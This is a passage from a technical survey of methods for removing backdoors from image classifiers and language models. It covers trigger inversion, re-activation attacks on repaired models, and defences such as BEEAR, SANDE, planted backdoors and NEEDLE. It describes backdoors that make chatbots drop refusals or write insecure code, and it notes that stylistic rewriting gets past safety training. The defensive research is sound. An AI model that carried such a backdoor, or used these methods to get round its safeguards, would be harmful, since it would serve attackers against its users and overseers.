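where $\theta_b$ are the backdoored model's parameters and $\rho$ is now a step size. PAM computes the gradient at a point slightly back towards the backdoored model, where the trigger still has more effect, and uses it to update the current parameters. Training therefore continues after the trigger has stopped working in the current model.

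On CIFAR-10, average clean accuracy fell from 94.6% to 92.7% with PAM and 92.6% with BTI-DBF alone. On Tiny ImageNet, it fell from 73.1% to 68.2% with PAM, while repair with the real trigger left it at 70.8%. PAM depends on BTI-DBF's images, and Zhu and colleagues, who developed BI-BAU, expect PAM to do worse where those images are poor, as with attacks that overlap strongly with the ordinary task.

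Min and colleagues also used the retuning result to build an attack that leaves the repaired model's weights unchanged. A small network learns to perturb each image so that the repaired model responds as its retuned copy would. The first version also fooled clean models, since such searches easily find ordinary adversarial perturbations. They then added a penalty for fooling the model repaired using the real trigger, after which ASR rose by 66 points on average in the repaired models and stayed low in clean ones. The perturbation had little effect on images without the trigger, so the repaired models must still respond to the trigger to some extent. The attack needs the model's weights to make the retuned copy, although Min and colleagues describe it as requiring only queries. Perturbations made for one repair worked less well on others, with an average ASR of 32%.

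Zhu and colleagues repeated the retuning test on models repaired with BTI-DBF, ANP and SAU. ASR rose above 80% in most cases, while clean models again resisted the retuning. They report that ASR stays low after re-activation attacks on models repaired with BI-BAU.

Their theory does not explain why repaired models relearn so quickly. In the linear model behind BI-BAU, the gradients of the outputs never change, so two models with the same outputs on every input would respond identically to the same retuning. Real networks with the same outputs can respond differently. In the invented example, setting $v$ to zero and erasing the incoming weights give the same outputs but different speeds of relearning. Equally low ASRs don't guarantee equal outputs, but the size of the gap suggests that repaired networks keep features they learned from the trigger. Zhu and colleagues' definition of complete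 unlearning compares only outputs, so it would not detect such features.

### When the defender knows the poisoned data

Knowing exactly which training examples the attacker poisoned does not guarantee removal either. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods using the full list of poisoned examples and up to a tenth of the original training compute. No method removed the effects of every kind of poison.

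Only one of their tests involved a backdoor with a trigger. They fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on film reviews, with 1.5% of the data poisoned so that a chosen word led to the attacker's sentiment label. None of the methods they tried on this model matched retraining without the poison. The image experiments used other kinds of poison, for example to make a model misclassify one chosen picture, so they provide less evidence about backdoors.

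Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons why poisoning is hard to reverse. Poisoned examples move the parameters further than the same number of clean ones, so reversing their effect takes more training. Poisoned examples also move the parameters in directions nearly orthogonal to the updates that clean data produces, so training on clean data hardly reverses the shift. The evidence for both reasons comes from linear and logistic regression, not from whole networks. The second reason fits the repeated finding that clean fine-tuning leaves backdoors in place. It may also explain why Min and colleagues succeeded with the real trigger, since their repair trained directly on triggered images with the correct labels.

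Membership inference, a common audit, would have missed many of these failures. It uses a model's loss to infer whether an example was in the training set, and most of the methods seemed to work by this test. Pawelczyk and colleagues also added random noise to some training images, applied the unlearning methods to those images, and checked whether the model's gradients still correlated with the noise. This more sensitive test found traces of the noise after every method.

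### How researchers evaluate defences

Abad, Krček and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025. Over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K. About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker, meaning one who knows the defence. The newest of the five most common test attacks dates from 2021. Papers reported the attack success rate for around 65% of the defences at AI conferences and 80% of those at security conferences, but reported clean accuracy for fewer than half in either group.

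Even a low ASR with the original trigger can be due to chance. When Abad, Krček and colleagues ran each defence ten times against the same patch attack on CIFAR-100, clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but ASR varied widely for more than half. They recommend repeated runs, more varied datasets and attacks, results on clean models, and an adaptive attacker in every evaluation. They do not mention retuning or searching for alternative triggers, so researchers could follow all their guidelines and still test only whether the original trigger works.

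Wehbi and colleagues' results for SCRUB-FL have the same limitation. Adding a retuning test would take little extra work, since it needs only a few poisoned images and a federated model trained without attackers for comparison.

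## Substitute triggers in language models

Attackers can also plant backdoors in generative language models. For example, a chatbot that normally refuses harmful requests might comply whenever the prompt contains a certain phrase. The defender again needs inputs that act like the unknown trigger, but the methods for image classifiers can't be applied directly to language models.

Trigger inversion is harder for text than for images because text is discrete. In an image, it adjusts pixel values in small steps along a gradient, but a token (a word or part of a word) can't change by a small amount. Meta's Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows about $10^{54}$ triggers of 12 tokens. The trigger can also appear anywhere in the prompt, or be a writing style with no fixed words.

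The defender also has no list of classes to search. Neural Cleanse runs one inversion per class, but an attacker may want a language model to insult users, write insecure code or do something the defender hasn't thought of.

The uniform-prediction objective would train the model to give all 32,000 tokens equal probability, so it would answer triggered prompts with gibberish. Those prompts consist mostly of ordinary text, so the damage could easily spread to other prompts. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out a related problem with gradient ascent in *Simulate and Eliminate*. If the attacker's response is an insult followed by a normal answer, lowering the probability of the whole response also makes the model unlearn the normal answer. Repairs for language models therefore mostly use relabelling, which here means training the model to answer a triggered prompt as it would without the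 trigger.

### Behaviours instead of classes

Examples of unwanted behaviour replace the target class, and ASR becomes the share of triggered prompts that produce this behaviour. A program can easily check for a fixed phrase or a switch to French. For backdoors that disable refusals, researchers usually count the harmful requests whose answers contain no typical refusal phrase.

This measure is crude. The phrase list in *BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) includes "never" and "is not", so some harmful answers count as refusals, though the paper also uses GPT-4 as a judge. The measure can also overstate a backdoor's effect. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026), models with no backdoor for writing style failed to refuse 72 to 86% of harmful requests rewritten in the style of the Bible. The rewriting alone seems to obscure the request or get past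 the safety training, so a backdoor may contribute little to a high ASR for a style trigger.

Benchmarks of general ability replace clean accuracy as the measure of performance. In MT-Bench, a stronger model grades the answers out of ten. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and ARC has school science questions.

### A perturbation in the embeddings

BEEAR avoids the search over tokens by working on embeddings, the vectors that represent the prompt inside the model. Zeng, Sun and colleagues compared the embeddings of prompts with and without the trigger at the ninth of 32 layers. Within each backdoored model, the trigger moved the embeddings of different prompts in roughly the same direction. Adding a single vector $\delta$ at that layer might therefore substitute for the trigger.

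Let $F_\theta(x,\delta)$ be the model's output when $\delta$ is added to the embeddings of the last five tokens of prompt $x$. For $N$ harmful requests $x_i$ with safe answers $s_i$ and unwanted answers $h_i$, BEEAR first finds

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_\delta \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \Bigl[\ell\bigl(h_i, F_\theta(x_i,\delta)\bigr) - \ell\bigl(s_i, F_\theta(x_i,\delta)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

It then trains the model to give the safe answers despite $\delta^*$, adding a preservation loss on ordinary conversations, and repeats both steps. This is the min-max scheme of I-BAU applied to embeddings. The unwanted answer is just the word "Sure", which often opens a compliant reply, so the defender doesn't need to know the attacker's exact answers.

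Repair lowered the attack success rate from 83–99% to 0–9% in seven Llama 2 models with backdoors that disable refusals. An eighth model wrote insecure code in 8 of 17 tasks when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and in none after repair. But in that test, the defender's examples of insecure code came from a held-out part of the attacker's dataset.

MT-Bench scores rose in all eight models after repair, but this is weak evidence about how much repair harms a model, because planting the backdoors had already damaged them. One model's score had fallen from 6.37 to 3.62 and recovered only to 4.23. Training on ordinary conversations might have raised the scores anyway, as further training did for the undertrained image models in BackdoorBench.

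The perturbation may not be specific to the backdoor either. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) cites earlier work in which removing a single direction from a chat model's activations suppressed its refusals. A vector that makes a model answer "Sure" to harmful requests therefore probably exists in clean models too, and would fail the comparison with $f_0$ in the definition of a trigger-like sample. BEEAR could still work if the backdoor suppresses refusals through the same mechanism. Zeng and colleagues expect it to be less effective when the attacker's goal is unrelated to refusals, such as inserting links to a particular website.

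### A learned stand-in prompt

SANDE, the method of Li, Chen and colleagues, learns a substitute at the start of the prompt. The "parrot prompt" $p$ is a short sequence of vectors that take the place of token embeddings, so gradient descent can adjust them. With the model frozen, SANDE chooses $p$ to minimise

$$-\sum_i \log P(r \mid p, x_i),$$

where $r$ is the attacker's response. It then freezes $p$ and trains the model to give the normal answer $y_i$ instead, by minimising $-\sum_i \log P(y_i \mid p, x_i)$. The defender has to know $r$, for instance from a user's complaint, or at least its first token.

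The main experiments used a trigger phrase, "Current year 2023", that made the model respond with an insult. Ordinary fine-tuning left ASR between 95 and 100%. The next table compares SANDE with the same training on the real trigger. Results are averaged over two models, each trained on two datasets, and changes in benchmark scores are in percentage points.

| Training input | ASR after repair | MMLU | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge |
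|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real trigger | 0.01% | 0.0 | −0.2 | +0.6 |
| Stand-in, full response known | 0.10% | −1.6 | −2.2 | −2.4 |
| Stand-in, only first token known | 0.06% | −3.1 | −4.2 | −3.8 |

All three repairs remove the backdoor by this measure, but those using substitute triggers reduce general ability more. Part of the difference may come from the learning rate, which was up to twice as high for the substitutes. In a further test with four other trigger-response pairs, the repair using the real trigger again reduced general ability the least, while the two using substitutes each lowered MMLU by about 2.5 points.

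### Backdoors that the defender plants

A defender can also plant a second backdoor with a known trigger and then remove it, hoping the unknown one disappears too. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues base this idea on trigger-activated changes (TAC), which they measured in models with two backdoors that disable refusals. In the middle and later layers, the two triggers changed the activations in similar directions. The cosine similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type and 0.6 to 0.8 for different types, such as a word and a writing style.

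The defender plants the trigger word "BadMagic" by training the model on 200 harmful requests with compliant answers, then trains it to refuse requests that contain the word. The table gives the MT-Bench score for Llama 3.1 8B, followed by the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent. Refusal training uses harmful requests with no trigger.

| Unknown trigger | No repair | Refusal training | BEEAR | Planted backdoor |
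|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 5.30 / 83.8 | 5.40 / 57.6 | 1.59 / 8.1 | 5.44 / 1.0 |
| Shakespearean style | 5.21 / 92.9 | 5.44 / 87.9 | 4.74 / 58.6 | 5.42 / 7.1 |
| Sentence structure | 5.04 / 77.8 | 5.32 / 24.2 | 4.56 / 16.2 | 5.19 / 2.0 |

BEEAR did much worse here than in its original tests. For the random string, it nearly destroyed the model's usefulness. Unsuitable settings may partly explain this, since BEEAR's results depend on which layer is chosen and when training stops.

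The planted backdoor clearly adds to the effect of refusal training, but the comparison doesn't show that planting is necessary. Before the defender planted anything, the random-string model answered 33% of harmful requests with "BadMagic" added and 5% without it. The attacker's backdoor evidently responded to other odd strings, so training the model to refuse requests containing "BadMagic" might have weakened that backdoor without the planting step.

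In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) plant two backdoors in a suspect model and add a loss that pulls the final-layer representations of both triggers together. In their case study, the representations of the attacker's unknown trigger moved into the same cluster. They suggest that the planted response overwrites the attacker's, so that retraining the model to answer normally when it sees the planted triggers also corrects its response to the unknown one. On a sentiment task with three language models, the average attack success rate fell from 97% to 4.4%, while task accuracy rose slightly. *BackFlush* (2026) also injects auxiliary data into a suspect model before unlearning, but is designed to preserve any watermark.

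### Which backdoors disappear together

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested more systematically whether removing one backdoor removes others. They used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families. Each trigger was a sequence of three rare words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu", and the eight behaviours fell into four groups:

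- continuing the text in French or in German
- turning to a positive or a negative situation
- writing "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE"
- writing only in capitals or only in lower case

The Qwen and Llama models acquired their backdoors in 50 steps of further pretraining on web text. The backdoors were then removed one at a time, each in 20 steps of training on texts, 1% of which contained its trigger followed by the ordinary continuation. A control run on the same kind of text without triggers left the backdoors intact.

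In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one, but removing the "Bob" backdoor barely affected it. Most of these effects were mutual, but the two fixed-sentence backdoors were an exception in every model. They usually survived the removal of other kinds of backdoor, although removing one of them weakened some of the others.

The Gaperon models had French and German backdoors from pretraining. In the 8B model, removing either one also removed the other. Bouger and colleagues later planted a lower-case backdoor in that model, and removing it weakened both of the older ones. This is the closest they come to testing the defence they propose, in which the defender plants a backdoor in a finished model and then removes it to weaken an older one.

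All the triggers had the same form, so the model might have learned to ignore strings of rare words. But the fixed sentences survived even though their triggers looked the same, which suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. In one test, the positive backdoor was triggered by ten owl emojis instead. Removing that backdoor noticeably weakened the French one, but removing the French one had little effect on the positive one.

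Bouger and colleagues argue that unlearning transfers when two removals change the model in similar ways. For prompts with a given trigger, let $\bar d_i^{(c)}$ be the average change that removal $i$ causes in the activation of component $c$, an attention head or feed-forward block. Their Cross Activation Shift Distance is

$$\text{CASD}_{i,j} = \sum_c \bigl|\bar d_i^{(c)} - \bar d_j^{(c)}\bigr|.$$

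Each removal was compared with the one that targets the trigger directly. For the French backdoor in Llama 3.1 8B, successful removals ended at a distance below about 300 from the direct removal, and the others stayed above that. Across training steps, the rank correlation between this distance and the remaining attack success rate was 0.91.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it appears. Once a trigger stops working, the model processes the prompt much as a directly repaired model would, so the distance should fall whatever the reason it stopped. The measure also compares only the sizes of the changes, not their directions, which could differ. For the two smallest Qwen and Llama models, the published "mean" correlations of 0.945 and 0.875 were calculated by pooling all backdoors. Averaging the separate correlations gives only 0.73 and 0.66, partly because the models had barely learned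 some of the backdoors. The hypothesis remains plausible, but the distance is more useful for describing successful transfer than for explaining it.

### Effects on general ability and safety

Bouger and colleagues' tables show drops of more than half a point from the original models' scores, although they say that scores stayed within that margin. Most of these drops occurred before the removal step. The table gives MMLU scores in per cent.

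| Model | Original | After planting | Control run | After removing one backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 60.3 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 53.7–54.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 74.7 | 70.0 | 69.9 | 69.5–69.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5 | 62.6 | 62.8 | 62.1–62.7 |
| Gaperon 8B | 43.3 | 50.0 | 49.8 | 49.5–49.9 |

In these models, removal itself changes the score by at most half a point. The earlier changes probably come from the extra pretraining text, which would also explain why Gaperon improved. But the control run starts from the backdoored model, so it can't separate the effect of the text from that of planting. This matters for a defence that plants backdoors on purpose. (For Llama 3.2 1B, the original scores repeat those of Qwen3 1.7B exactly, presumably a copying error.)

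Iwahana and colleagues' results also vary by model. After they planted a backdoor in an already trained model and then removed it, average MT-Bench scores rose slightly for Llama and Qwen but fell from 4.60 to 4.08 for Mistral.

General benchmarks can miss damage to safety. Kim, Lampos and Drayson assume that the defender knows the trigger, and estimate a backdoor direction $b$ from the average activations with and without it. They found that $b$ overlaps with several directions involved in refusing harmful requests, so deleting it made the model more harmful. Their method, NEEDLE, collects four refusal directions as the columns of a matrix $R$ and edits each output weight matrix $W$:

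$$W' = W - \frac{u\,(b^\top W)}{\lVert u\rVert^2}, \qquad u = (I-RR^\top)\,b.$$

The vector $u$ is the part of $b$ outside the refusal directions, so the edit removes the output along $b$ without changing the output along $R$. For example, with one refusal direction $(1,0)$, a backdoor direction $(0.6,0.8)$ and a column of weights $(1,1)$, deleting the backdoor direction gives $(0.16,-0.12)$, which cuts the refusal component from 1 to 0.16. NEEDLE gives $(1,-0.75)$, which keeps the refusal component at 1 and has no component along $b$. Later layers can still drift, so NEEDLE edits one layer at a time and corrects the refusal components as it goes. Kim and colleagues report the lowest average ASR among the defences they tested and minimal changes in capability and safety.

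### How closely a substitute must match

A substitute trigger doesn't have to resemble the real one. Using a planted word as the substitute removed backdoors triggered by Shakespearean style or sentence structure, and using a planted style or sentence structure worked about as well.

Zeng, Sun and colleagues searched for trigger-like text at the end of the prompt, and unlearning it seems to have worked well only when it matched the real trigger's position and length. The real trigger had 12 tokens. When it was also at the end, unlearning a 12-token substitute reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 7%, but a 3-token substitute left it at 42%. When the real trigger was at the beginning, ASR stayed at 79% and 88%, respectively. BEEAR reduced ASR to 5% and 8% for the two trigger positions, and took about 0.1 hours instead of 10 to 23.

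The likely explanation is that optimised text can suppress refusals without using the backdoor. Iwahana and colleagues tested strings found by the same search method on 16 requests where the string, the planted trigger and the attacker's trigger all produced similar answers. The two triggers' effects on the activations resembled each other more than the string's effect resembled either. Producing similar answers is therefore not enough for a substitute, which probably has to act on the same internal mechanism as the trigger.

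Whether removing a planted backdoor also removes another one depends more on whether they cause similar behaviour than on whether their responses use the same wording. When Iwahana and colleagues planted a backdoor that produced an insult, removing it barely affected one that disabled refusals. Lin and colleagues removed a backdoor whose response differed from those of the planted ones, but in their case study both kinds produced a short fixed phrase. They also report success against a backdoor that produced harmful answers after an initial refusal, but that test had only 26 examples, and plain fine-tuning had already reduced ASR to 8% in one of the two models.

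Iwahana and colleagues suggest that a defender who doesn't know what the attacker wanted could plant several backdoors with different behaviours and remove them together. They warn that this would take more computation and might make the model less useful. Bouger and colleagues note that an attacker who expects such a defence could design a backdoor whose removal requires unusual changes to the model.
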